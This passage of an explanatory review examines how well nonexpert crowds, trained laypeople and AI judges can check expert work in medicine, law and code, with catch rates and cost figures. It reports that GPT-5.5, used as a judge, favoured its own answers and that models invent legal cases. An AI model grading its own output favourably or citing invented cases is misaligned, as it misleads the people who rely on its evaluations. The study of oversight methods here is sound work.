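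| Group | Workers | Time to collect answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masters status, training optional | 25 | 2 days | 0.93 |
| Masters | 19 | 13 days | 0.89 |
| No masters status, training compulsory | 20 | 11 days | 0.94 |

Masters took the longest to recruit and were the worst at telling healthy images from unhealthy ones, which is another reason to doubt platform ratings. The workers with compulsory training were the best at this, by a small margin, but also raised the most false alarms. Their majority vote correctly classified only 62.5% of the healthy images, while the other groups' majorities were right on at least 90% of both healthy and unhealthy images. Training seems to have made people more willing to call an image unhealthy. An employer could correct for that by requiring more than a simple majority to flag an image.

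Crowds do worse on more complicated questions. Mitry and colleagues cite another study of diabetic eye images in which correct answers fell from 81% to 50% when workers had to choose between four categories instead of two.

### A game for reading lung ultrasound

Ultrasound of a congested lung shows bright vertical streaks called B-lines. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024) had players of a phone app called DiagnosUs classify short clips as having no B-lines, separate ("discrete") B-lines, or B-lines merged into a broad band ("confluent"). Anyone with an iPhone could play, and the most accurate players won small cash prizes.

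After some clips, the app showed the player the correct label, and each player's score was the share they had got right among the last 50 of these clips. The researchers counted an opinion only if the player had already classified 25 scored clips and had a score of at least 80% at the time. The three labels were equally common among the scored clips, so a player who always answered "no B-lines" would have scored about 33%, even though that was the right answer for 70% of the test clips. Of 426 players, 114 qualified at some point.

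Six specialists had independently labelled the 198 test clips, and their majority vote was the reference standard. The crowd's majority vote matched that standard slightly more often than the average specialist did.

| Specialists' majority label | Test clips | Crowd's agreement | Average specialist's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No B-lines | 138 | 99.3% | 91.5% |
| Discrete B-lines | 36 | 50.0% | 63.9% |
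| Confluent B-lines | 24 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| All clips | 198 | 87.9% | 85.0% |

The overall difference could be due to chance, but the comparison also favours the specialists, because each specialist's own answers helped set the standard. When Duggan and colleagues compared each specialist with the majority of the other five, the average specialist scored 80.8% and the crowd 87.4%.

The crowd scored higher overall because it classified about 11 more of the clips without B-lines correctly than the average specialist did. On clips with discrete B-lines, it classified about five fewer correctly. The average specialist would have scored higher overall if the test had contained fewer than about 1.8 clips without B-lines for each clip with discrete ones. A hospital looking for early signs of congestion would care most about discrete B-lines, and the crowd missed or misclassified half of those.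 But there were only 36 such clips, so the crowd's disadvantage on them could be due to chance.

Some of the crowd's mistakes may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous clips. On average, 89% of the specialists agreed with one another on clips where the crowd's label matched the standard, compared with 60% on the other clips. When at least 80% of the crowd agreed on a label, that label matched the standard 96% of the time, so a hospital could accept those labels and send the remaining clips to a specialist.

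The labels were also cheap. Prizes totaled $1,100, or about three cents for each opinion that counted. Seven such opinions per clip gave nearly the crowd's best accuracy and cost about 22 cents, not including any fee the app's owner, Centaur Labs, would charge.

### Skin features and stained cells

In *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, Kentley, Weber and colleagues (2023) used the same app for magnified photographs of moles and melanomas. Players said whether a feature, such as dots or a network pattern, was present. The researchers dropped anyone who scored below 83% on images with known answers. They used Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, to measure how well the remaining players agreed with a panel of dermatologists. The median kappa was between 0.71 and 0.84, depending on the feature.

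Blood vessels were a partial exception. Players agreed with one another about vessels (0.80) about as much as dermatologists did (0.79), but players agreed somewhat less with the dermatologists (0.73). The app's tutorial had left out several types of vessel, which may have led players to make the same mistakes. An employer who measured only the agreement among players would have missed their lower agreement with dermatologists.

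Neither app study tested a purely nonexpert crowd. In the ultrasound study, 53% of the players whose opinions counted reported medical experience, and they supplied 65% of those opinions. In the skin study, at least 60% of the players who gave an occupation were doctors, medical students, nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and two were dermatologists. The app attracts people who want to practise. Both papers have authors from Centaur Labs.

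In *Crowdsourcing scoring of immunohistochemistry images* (Irshad, Oh and colleagues, 2017), ordinary paid workers on the platform CrowdFlower examined images of breast cancer tissue stained to show whether the cells had oestrogen receptors. Cells with the receptor turn brown and cells without it turn blue. Workers first had to pass a test of five images, and every set of five images after that contained a hidden test image. The researchers removed anyone whose accuracy on the test images fell below 60%.

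Irshad and colleagues tried two versions of the task on 5,338 images from 1,853 patients. In one, workers estimated the percentage of brown cells by eye. In the other, they clicked on every brown and blue cell, and the researchers calculated the percentage.

| Method | Agreement with pathologist on whether the patient's cancer was positive | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating by eye | 83% | $282 | 4 hours |
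| Clicking on each cell | 87% | $2,280 | 472 hours |
| Commercial image software | 81% | Not reported | Not reported |

Workers who estimated by eye seem to have overlooked pale blue cells, which made cancers look more positive than they were. Counting cells required less judgement and improved the results, but it cost about $27 for each additional patient classified correctly. The crowd outperformed software that dates from 2017 or earlier, so this result is weak evidence of how a crowd would compare with today's software.

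### What these crowds needed from experts

Experts made all of these results possible, although they did a small part of the labelling.

| Study | Expert contribution |
|---|---|
| Retina | Two clinicians and two graders chose and classified 100 photographs |
| Lung ultrasound | Six specialists each labelled 393 clips |
| Skin features | Twenty specialists labelled 248 images, and seven dermatologists repeated the crowd's task |
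| Breast cancer tissue | Pathologists labelled 250 test images for one task and 100 for the other |

The experts' most important contribution was the answer-key items, because the researchers used them to teach the crowd, select its best members and measure the result. These items needn't take long to produce. The ultrasound specialists spent about ten hours in all, an average of 1.7 hours each, and the crowd then labelled another 1,991 clips.

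Experts also made the tasks easier by choosing the images and simplifying the question. For the skin study, clinicians submitted 964 clear pictures of particular features, and three experts chose 248 of them. Specialists had labelled 31 features but often disagreed, so the researchers merged the features into nine groups and dropped three that still caused too much disagreement. Players qualified on images where the specialists had mostly agreed. A crowd that did well under those conditions might do much worse on the unselected photographs that come into a clinic.

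The reference standard was uncertain. Agreement among three pathologists who labelled the same breast cancer images as positive or not had a kappa of only 0.43. If experts disagree that much, some of a reviewer's apparent errors will be errors in the answer key, and the employer will underestimate good reviewers.

Better ways of combining labels may reduce how much experts have to correct. *Learning from crowds in digital pathology using scalable variational Gaussian processes* (López-Pérez, Amgad and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm trained on labels that 20 medical students and recent graduates had given to regions of breast tissue. The algorithm estimated how reliable each person was for each type of tissue, much as Dawid and Skene's method does, while learning to classify the images. It did about as well with uncorrected labels as a similar algorithm did with labels that senior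 pathologists had corrected, though the researchers needed the pathologists' labels to establish this.

### Drug interactions in product labels

Nonexperts can be suited to reading medical documents if the answer is in the text. US drug labels describe how a medicine interacts with other medicines, but mostly in ordinary prose that has been hard to convert into a database automatically. In *Using Nonexperts for Annotating Pharmacokinetic Drug-Drug Interaction Mentions in Product Labeling*, Hochheiser, Ning and colleagues (2016) asked students with some training in chemistry to find each interaction and record which drug affects the other. The students received a half-day of training and written guidelines.

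Three students and one drug expert finished the work. Across 205 label sections, the students had F1 scores of 0.61, 0.66 and 0.67, compared with 0.68 for the expert and 0.46 for the researchers' software. F1 falls with both missed interactions and wrong answers. One expert is too few to show that students are as good as experts in general, but there is no sign of a large gap.

In one part of the study, participants checked possible interactions that software had already marked. Only 42 of the software's 135 suggestions were right. The students rejected about 94% of the wrong suggestions and 28% of the right ones. The expert rejected all of the wrong ones but also 55% of the right ones, perhaps because of a stricter reading of the guidelines.

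Checking was clearly worthwhile with software this poor. But at the same catch and false rejection rates, the students would lower accuracy if more than about 77% of the suggestions were right. They also missed many interactions that the software had missed, though each student found more of these than the expert did. Everyone scored lower in this part than in the first, unassisted part, and participants complained about having to delete so many false suggestions. The suggestions may not have caused the lower scores, since scores were also fairly low in a final part without them.

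Crowd workers do better on simpler questions. Hochheiser and colleagues cite a study in which Mechanical Turk workers were more than 95% accurate at deciding whether a drug treats a disease mentioned on its label.

These reviewers needed to know only what was on the label, and labels can be wrong. The same paper cites research on drugs that interact with warfarin that found missing or inadequate information in 15% of the relevant labels. A nonexpert who copied every label perfectly would reproduce those gaps, while a pharmacist might notice some of them.

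### Readers' trust in written medical advice

The results are much worse when nonexperts judge free-text advice without a document to check it against. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied such judgments in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), later published in the journal NEJM AI as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025). They took 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer them, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four doctors rated 56% of GPT-3's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low.

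One question was whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 answered that it might, but was not guaranteed to. The HealthTap doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by draining the air with a tube. GPT-3's answer sounds suitably cautious, and someone who doesn't know the cause has little reason to reject it.

The researchers selected 30 answers written by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written each one.

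| Answer | Readers who judged it valid | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average willingness to follow it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-accuracy AI | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Low-accuracy AI | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Readers accepted low-accuracy AI answers at least as often as doctors' answers. Another 98 people tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, as expected from guessing.

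If "not valid" counts as a rejection, these readers had a catch rate of 13% and a false rejection rate of 5%. On two-option questions, reviewers with those rates would lower accuracy if the model was right more than about 72% of the time. They would be slightly more useful if a doctor checked the answers they rejected. Out of 1,000 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, they would reject 58, of which 13 would be bad. The doctor would find a little over twice as many bad answers this way as by checking 58 at random, but 87 bad answers would still get through.

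These figures probably understate what nonexperts can do. Shekar and colleagues asked participants to imagine being the patient, and didn't select them for skill, train them or ask them to look for errors. The low-accuracy answers also included some that most of the doctors had rated "maybe" and none had rated wrong.

The doctors' ratings may have been biased too. Doctors who knew which answers came from the AI rated those answers as less accurate than other doctors' answers, while six doctors who didn't know the source saw no significant difference. The study labeled answers as high or low accuracy using ratings from the doctors who knew the source, so some of the low-accuracy answers that readers accepted may have been reasonable. Employers who ask experts to write answer keys should hide the source of each answer from them.

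GPT-3 is also far behind current models. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit. Five doctors and ten people without medical training rated every answer from 1 to 5. The doctors rated qualities such as accuracy and completeness, while the lay raters rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether the advice gave clear steps.

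| Model | Accuracy (doctors) | Trustworthiness (lay) | Clear steps (lay) | Ease of understanding (lay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 4.03 | 3.98 | 4.36 | 3.83 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.87 | 4.03 |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 3.49 | 3.83 | 3.65 | 4.20 |

The doctors saw clear differences in accuracy between the models, while lay raters' trust barely varied. This doesn't show that lay raters can't recognise accurate advice, because nobody asked them to rate accuracy. Lay ratings for clear steps ranked the models in the same order as the doctors' accuracy ratings, but lay ratings for ease of understanding ranked them in the reverse order.

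Comparing individual answers is more informative. Lay trust correlated significantly with doctors' accuracy ratings for Gemini (0.47), but hardly at all for Claude (0.12) or ChatGPT (0.03). Both panels' ratings were so noisy that one could expect a correlation of at most about 0.5, even if both had measured the same thing. For ChatGPT and Gemini, trust correlated with how logically consistent the doctors found the answer. This suggests that people trust coherent answers, which can still be wrong, but thirty answers per model are too few to be confident about it.

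### Why a picture is easier to judge than an answer

The ultrasound game's method of training and selecting people would probably work less well for written advice. The same three labels applied to every clip, so a correction on one clip helped the player with the next, whereas a reviewer corrected about warfarin learns very little about insulin.

A clip also contains the sign the player is looking for, but the error in the warfarin answer is an omission. Searching doesn't reliably help people find what is missing, as Recchia and colleagues' freelancers showed on a set of questions that included some about surgery.

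Unlike an ultrasound clip, a wrong written answer usually comes with fluent reasons to accept it. In Shekar and colleagues' study, readers could tell almost nothing about an answer's accuracy from how clear it was. They rated their understanding of the AI's answers at 4.58 out of 5 when accuracy was high and 4.48 when it was low, against 3.97 for the doctors' answers.

Success at labelling images is therefore weak evidence that someone can oversee persuasive answers. Employers who want people to check written advice need to test them on written advice, including answers with important omissions.

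Hospitals may be able to make checking part of an AI's medical advice more like reading drug labels. A hospital could give a nonexpert reviewer its warfarin protocol and the patient's record, then ask whether the record mentions a mechanical heart valve and whether the AI's advice follows the protocol for such patients. A doctor would have to write those questions, but the hospital could reuse them for every patient on warfarin. Reviewers would still miss any exception that the protocol left out.

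### AI judges compared with specialists

If nonexperts struggle to judge written advice, AI judges might replace them. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with 149 practising US doctors. It used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. OpenEvidence answered them, and so did three models built for general use: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The doctors compared pairs of answers in their own specialty without knowing which system wrote which, and rated them on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

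Doctors and AI judges generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best, but often disagreed about the order of the other three systems. The study measured how closely their rankings matched using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Four systems make six pairs, so tau can be converted into the average number of pairs that the judge put in the same order as the doctors.

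| Judge | Average Kendall's tau | Pairs in the doctors' order, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 3.8 |
| All three models combined | −0.067 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 2.4 |

A random ranking would get three pairs right on average. GPT-5.5 did worse, partly because it favoured its own answers, which the doctors ranked last on all five qualities. Combining the three judges didn't help. A developer who used one of these models to choose between systems might well pick the best one, but couldn't rely on the rest of the ranking.

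The comparison is a stricter test of the AI judges than it appears. Doctors rated Claude and Gemini almost equally accurate, so a judge could lose credit for ranking that pair the other way, even though the difference was probably due to chance. The doctors also agreed only modestly with one another, with weighted kappas between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the qualities and 0.09 on ease of checking. The researchers gave the AI judges no special training for the task. OpenEvidence also ran the survey, the questions came from its own users, and only 1.2% of the doctors it contacted completed the evaluation.

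Feng and colleagues provide good evidence against replacing specialists with an untested AI judge. Their study included no nonexperts, so it provides no evidence that a nonexpert crowd would do better. It also can't show how many dangerous errors an AI judge would catch, because it measured preferences between answers.

### Reducing physician review in stages

Doctors could also check an AI closely at first and less as it builds a track record. For example, if a state let an AI prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments, it might reduce the physician's role in stages.

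| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

At the start, approvals would require a physician's credential, and nonexperts would have no part in them. Later, the system's track record would partly replace the physician's approval. The short list of treatments would limit the harm from a mistake, making it easier to justify checking less.

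If a physician who notices every error found none among the first 100 patients, the AI's true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without an error, the upper limit would be 0.6%.

Those limits depend on the reviewer's catch rate. If the physician noticed only half of the errors, a clean record on 100 patients would be compatible with an error rate of about 6%. With the 13% catch rate of Shekar and colleagues' readers, it would be compatible with about 23%. A programme that plans to reduce checking therefore needs to measure its reviewers' catch rate, which it could do by including fictitious patients whose prescriptions contain known mistakes.

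## Law: documents, case outcomes and legal advice

Nonexperts have done well at finding and classifying text in legal documents, and crowds chosen for past accuracy have predicted court decisions better than simple rules do. There is much less evidence about whether nonexperts can tell good legal advice from bad. Most of the legal studies asked people to do the work themselves, so they don't measure the catch rate or false rejection rate of people checking an AI's work. The closest test is Recchia and colleagues' experiments, which included questions on contract law and the law of evidence. Reviewers in those experiments did no better than the model.

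### Finding and classifying text

A website's privacy policy is a legal document that explains what the company does with visitors' data. In *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Websites' Privacy Policies* (2016), Wilson, Schaub and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers nine questions about each of 26 policies, such as whether the site shares visitors' location with other companies. Ten workers read each policy and had to mark the passages that supported their answers. They earned $6 a policy and took 24 minutes on average. Fewer than 4% had any formal legal training. Five graduate students with a background in law and public policy answered the same questions.

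The comparison included only the 194 of 234 questions on which at least four of the five trained annotators agreed. The researchers counted the crowd as having answered a question only if enough workers agreed. The figures below come from their later *Corrigendum for "Crowdsourcing Annotations for Websites' Privacy Policies"*, which fixed errors in the original analysis.

| Share of workers who had to agree | Questions the crowd answered, out of 194 | Answers that matched the trained annotators |
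|---|---|---|
| 60% | 182 | 92% |
| 70% | 161 | 93% |
| 80% | 140 | 96% |
| 90% | 103 | 98% |
| 100% | 48 | 98% |

An employer who required 80% agreement could accept 140 answers, about five of them wrong, and send the other 54 questions to a lawyer. But the answers to many questions were easy to guess. Under nearly every policy, the site collected contact details, and hardly any policy was clear about health information. In the original paper's results, which the correction changed somewhat, giving each question's most common answer for every policy would have matched the trained annotators about 86% of the time.

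Questions about sharing data were the hardest. On whether a policy allowed sharing financial information, the crowd failed to reach 80% agreement for 20 of the 26 policies, and the trained annotators failed for 15. Wilson and colleagues note that a policy may promise in one section not to share data and list exceptions much later. A reader who stops at the promise gets the answer wrong, as does a reviewer who accepts the warfarin advice without looking for exceptions.

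The crowd wasn't especially cheap. Ten workers cost $60 a policy. A trained annotator took 31 minutes a policy, so for the same money an employer could pay one lawyer working at that speed about $116 an hour, which is near the top of the range of platform medians for lawyers. But a crowd also provides a measure of agreement, which a single lawyer can't, and the employer can use it to decide which answers to check again.

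In a lawsuit, each side may have to review its own documents to find everything relevant to the other side's requests. *A user study of relevance judgments for E-discovery* (Wang and Soergel, 2010) compared four law students with four students of library and information science on this task. All eight received the same written guidelines and judged 100 documents for each of four requests, two about tobacco companies and two about the energy company Enron. Half of the documents were relevant.

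*Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users' Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery* (Wang, 2011) gives more detailed results. Both groups found 65% of the relevant documents. The law students correctly dismissed 88% of the irrelevant ones and the library students 82%. Overall, the law students judged about 77% of documents correctly and the library students about 73%. Scores varied far more between individuals than between the two groups. Law students had both the lowest and the highest scores for finding relevant documents on a single request (26% and 88%), though on different requests.

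The six-point gap on irrelevant documents would matter more in a real case, where most documents are irrelevant. Suppose 50 documents out of 1,000 are relevant. At these rates, both groups would find about 33 of them, but the library students would wrongly mark 171 irrelevant documents as relevant, compared with 114 for the law students. A senior lawyer checking the library students' selections would have 57 more documents to read for no benefit. But with only four people in each group, the gap could easily be due to who happened to volunteer.

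Good guidelines seem to have partly made up for participants' lack of legal knowledge. Participants found a request about an accounting rule the easiest of the four because its guidelines listed key terms, and they judged many of its documents correctly without feeling they understood them. A vendor's eDiscovery Daily Blog describes a similar experiment by William Webber, in which two careful high-school students were about as reliable as professional reviewers. But Wang cites a study by Efthimiadis and Hotchkiss, who concluded that legal training is critical for judging whether a document is relevant to a legal proceeding.

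Experience made little difference among legal professionals in a third kind of review, called due diligence. Before one company buys another, lawyers read the target's contracts for terms that could cause trouble, such as a clause that lets a customer leave if the company changes hands. In *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence* (Roegiest and McNulty, 2019), nine legal professionals at Kira Systems, which makes contract-review software, marked passages on five such topics in 50 short contracts. Four had substantial experience of due diligence and five had less.

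One of the researchers reviewed the contracts separately to provide a standard. The less experienced group found 75% of the passages in that standard and the more experienced group 71%. Agreement with the standard, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.67 for both. All nine were legal professionals who knew the company's definitions of the topics, so the study can't show that laypeople would do as well. It suggests only that extra years in this specialty don't help legally trained people much with finding the passages.

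### What counts as right when lawyers disagree

Even the nine professionals often disagreed about how much text to mark. On one topic, the number of passages they marked ranged from 37 to 83, partly because some marked a few long passages and others marked many short ones. A reviewer who marked one sentence where the standard had a paragraph would have found the right place, but might have left out a condition that the senior lawyer needed.

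Lawyers also disagree about what a text means. For *Can LLMs Read Privacy Policies Like Lawyers?* (Marotta-Wurgler and Stein, 2025), pairs of law students answered 64 questions about each of 162 privacy policies. The researchers met each pair weekly for ten weeks, correcting mistakes and rewording confusing questions until disagreement stopped falling. The remaining disagreement came mostly from ambiguous or contradictory policies and from hard questions on which careful readers could reasonably differ. Students agreed most about whether a policy contained a particular clause, such as one that stops customers from joining a class action. They agreed less about what companies could do with people's data, and tended to report less confidence in the answers on which they disagreed.

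AI models had trouble with similar questions. GPT-4 and Claude 3, both now old, did fairly well on simple questions about whether a policy contained a particular term, but only somewhat better than random guessing on complex questions about sharing and security. An AI judge with the same weakness would help least with the questions nonexperts find hardest.

In document review, the senior lawyer in charge can decide what counts as "relevant". Wang's test documents came from a research competition in which teams could appeal the official judgments to such a lawyer. The lawyers reversed 79% of the appealed judgments in 2008 and 91% in 2009. Teams presumably appealed only where they expected to win, so these figures don't show that most judgments were wrong. In another study that Wang cites, two teams of professional reviewers judged the same 5,000 documents and agreed on only 70%. A nonexpert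 who matches the official answer 73% of the time may therefore be about as good as a second professional, although the two studies used different mixes of documents.

As with the breast cancer images, disagreement like this can make a good reviewer look bad. If a model is right 95% of the time and a reviewer catches 40% of its errors, review breaks even when the reviewer rejects 2.1% of the correct answers. A reviewer who never rejects a sound answer, but reasonably disagrees with the answer key on 3% of the answers marked correct, would therefore appear to make the results worse.

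An employer can avoid this by dropping disputed items, as Wilson and colleagues did, but the score then doesn't measure how reviewers handle them. Marotta-Wurgler and Stein kept both students' answers and scored AI models on how closely their probabilities matched the split between the students. An employer could score human reviewers the same way, or include "lawyers would disagree" as a possible right answer.

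Laypeople might still struggle to recognise why a text doesn't settle a question. Wilson's workers found it hard to tell an unclear policy from one that didn't address the question, so the researchers merged the two answers. Lawyers may need to distinguish them. Marotta-Wurgler and Stein explain that when a contract doesn't address an issue, the law may supply a default rule, or the omission may itself violate a disclosure requirement.

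### Predicting what a court will decide

People's predictions of court decisions are easier to score, because the court eventually announces the outcome. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*, studied an online game in which anyone could predict how each US Supreme Court justice would vote. Its 7,284 players made more than 600,000 predictions about 425 cases between 2011 and 2017. The players ranged from novices to experts, so the study can't show how well nonexperts would have done alone.

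The Supreme Court usually takes a case to correct a lower court's error, so a simple strategy is to predict that it will always reverse the decision below. That would have been right in 64.6% of these cases. The researchers compared it with crowds that they built from the players' records, using only information available before each decision. Their most accurate crowd worked as follows:

1. For each new case, take every player's last prediction before the day of the decision.
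2. Drop anyone who had predicted fewer than five earlier cases.
3. Rank the remaining players by their accuracy on earlier cases and keep the top 22.
4. Give each player's vote a weight of *e*^(−0.1 × rank), so that the first player's vote counts about eight times as much as the 22nd's.
5. Add up the weighted votes for each justice and predict the side with the larger total.
6. When the court announces its decision, update everyone's record.

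| Method | Cases predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always predict reversal | 64.6% |
| Majority of all players | 66.4% |
| Player with the best record | 65.7% |
| Player with the best record over at least five cases | 72.8% |
| Top 22 players, weighted by rank | 80.8% |

The majority vote of all players beat the simple strategy by only about eight cases out of 425, which could be luck. Following the player with the best record helped only when the researchers required a record of at least five cases. Without that minimum, a newcomer who had predicted one case correctly had a perfect record.

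The 80.8% overstates how well an employer would do, because it comes from the best of the 277,201 ways of building a crowd that the researchers tried. The median crowd gives a fairer estimate of what selection adds. It beat the simple strategy by 9.6 percentage points, which puts it at about 74%. That is about eight points better than a majority vote of all players, and slightly better than the roughly 70% that statistical models of the court had achieved at the time. The exact settings mattered little, and ten players with at least ten cases each would also have done well. These results fit the earlier evidence for select crowds.

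Selecting the best people from a crowd can't help if none of them can do the task well. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, gave 41 final-year students the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the court had found a violation of the right to a fair trial. The students answered once after reading the facts and again after reading the relevant law. They had two hours of training and then worked for eight hours.

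| Group | Students | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science students without legal training | 11 | 49.1% |
| Law students who had not studied the human rights convention | 20 | 53.2% |
| Law students who had studied it or worked on such cases | 10 | 48.3% |

The court had found a violation in 60% of the cases, so answering "violation" every time would have been more accurate than any of the three groups. About half of the students also received a structured guide to the court's reasoning. Those students worked faster but weren't significantly more accurate.

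Halfway through, the students saw eight practice cases with the real verdicts. Their scores before and after this practice were almost uncorrelated (0.033), so selecting the best scorers from the first half would not have improved results in the second. First-half scores also varied no more than chance would produce, so the students probably differed little in skill.

The students may have lacked the information they needed. They saw only the facts and, on the second attempt, the relevant law, whereas Supreme Court players could read the parties' arguments and follow the hearings. Mumford and colleagues suggest that people need to see earlier cases to predict a verdict. They didn't test practising human rights lawyers, who might have done better. Before paying to select people by their scores, an employer should check on a small group that scores on one batch of items predict scores on the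 next.

### Which advice people would act on

Legal advice has no verdict to score it against. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) studied how people in the UK react to such advice. The researchers wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, and collected one short answer to each from ChatGPT-4o and one from a lawyer who specialised in the subject. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer.

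| Participants | Told who wrote the answer? | Model's answers | Lawyers' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | No | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 78 (repeat with new people) | No | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| 50 | Yes | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People who didn't know the source were significantly more willing to act on the model's answers. Among those who knew, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Another 110 people tried to tell which answers came from the model. Given one answer of each kind, they would have rated the lawyer's as more likely to come from a lawyer 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Readers of medical answers in Shekar and colleagues' study did slightly worse, no better than chance. But recognising a model's style doesn't help much with finding its mistakes, since a model's answer may be right and a lawyer's wrong.

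None of the three experiments measured whether people can detect legal errors. Schneiders and colleagues didn't assess whether any of the advice was correct, so participants may have preferred the model's answers because they were better. The model's answers were also shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170, and used more complex language. The lawyers tended to hedge, which may have made readers less willing to act on their advice even when the hedging was justified.

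In one of the questions, a landlord had told a tenant that a dog was fine, then threatened eviction because the contract banned pets. The model answered that the landlord's spoken consent might have changed the contract, if the tenant had evidence of it. The lawyer added that the lease might contain a clause allowing changes only in writing, and that the Supreme Court confirmed in *Rock Advertising* that such clauses are binding. A layperson reading the model's answer would have no particular reason to look for that clause.

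Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that people without lawyers are the least able to notice an AI's mistakes and the most likely to cause them. They may leave out facts that they don't know are important, or start from a popular misconception that the model doesn't correct. A confident answer will seem even more credible to them if it agrees with what they already believed. Lou and Shin cite other research for parts of this argument, but they didn't measure how many mistakes such people miss. A paid reviewer has no personal stake in the case and may be more sceptical, but will often lack the same legal knowledge. A reviewer who sees only the question and the answer also can't tell what the person asking left out.

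### Dividing an answer about a lease

An employer can give laypeople the parts of a legal answer that they can check and leave the rest to a lawyer. Suppose the tenant uploads the lease and an AI replies: "Clause 12 bans pets. Clause 30 requires any change to be in writing. The Supreme Court upheld clauses like this in *Rock Advertising*, so your landlord's promise has no effect and you must give up the dog."

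| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Do clauses 12 and 30 exist, and do they say this? | A layperson with the lease |
| Does the lease have an amendment or attached letter about pets? | A layperson with all the documents |
| Does *Rock Advertising* exist, and did the Supreme Court decide it? | A layperson with a public database of judgments |
| Does the judgment support the AI's claim, and is it still good law? | A lawyer, though a layperson may find the passage |
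| Does the ruling apply to this kind of lease? | A lawyer |
| Can the landlord enforce the ban after promising that the dog was fine? | A lawyer |

The layperson's questions are worth asking because models invent cases, and even qualified lawyers may not check them. Schneiders and colleagues describe *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US lawyer relied on invented cases in a claim against an airline. A layperson with access to a database of judgments could have found that the cases weren't in it.

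Suppose the AI gets 100 of 1,000 such answers wrong, and 40 of those misquote the lease or cite a case that doesn't exist. A layperson who catches 38 of these and none of the other mistakes has a catch rate of 38%. Even if every rejection reversed the AI's conclusion, review would improve accuracy as long as the layperson wrongly rejected fewer than 38 of the 900 correct answers, or 4.2%. That seems achievable when the layperson only has to check whether some words appear in a document. A program could do much of this checking, probably more cheaply, so the employer should compare the two before hiring anyone.

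The other 60 mistakes would still get through. They might also become harder to notice, because a tenant told that a reviewer checked the answer may assume that the legal conclusion is right. The reviewer's form should therefore record only whether the clauses and the case exist, and leave it to the lawyer to judge whether the tenant can keep the dog.

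## Code: program behaviour, bugs and security flaws

Code differs from medical and legal advice because a computer can run it. Someone who can't read a payroll program can still enter a 45-hour week and see whether the overtime pay is right. They need to know the overtime rule but not the programming language, so a payroll clerk may judge the program's behaviour better than a programmer who has never done payroll.

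What people learn from running a program depends on the inputs they try. A payroll program can run smoothly on a 38-hour week and still get overtime wrong, so someone has to think of testing it with a longer week, such as 45 hours. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of scientists' accounts of checking AI-written code described running it, 19.4% described reading it, and only 2.8% mentioned a test suite.

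### Judging programs by their output

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, used software to choose the inputs. They wanted people who had never used SQL, a language for retrieving data from databases, to pick the right SQL program for a request in plain English. Their method has five steps:

1. Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, generates 4,000 programs for the request. The software discards those that don't run and groups those that give the same results on 1,000 random databases. It keeps the 16 most common groups, and each group's share of the programs becomes its starting probability.
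2. The software looks for a small database on which the likely programs disagree. It generates many large random databases, keeps the most informative one, and repeatedly deletes 5% of the records while trying to preserve the disagreement. The final database has at most 30 records.
3. A person sees the request, the database and up to six different outputs, and picks the right output or "none of the above".
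4. The software raises the probability of the programs that give the chosen output and lowers the others.
5. The person answers up to three questions about each request, or fewer if one program's probability passes 90%.

One request was to find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. Suppose Codex offers two programs. Program A lists the first names of dog owners and of cat owners, then returns every name on both lists. Program B returns the first name of each student who owns both animals. Program A starts with a probability of 60% and program B with 40%. The software finds this database:

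| Student | Pets |
|---|---|
| Alice Jones | Dog |
| Alice Smith | Cat |
| Ben Lee | Dog and cat |

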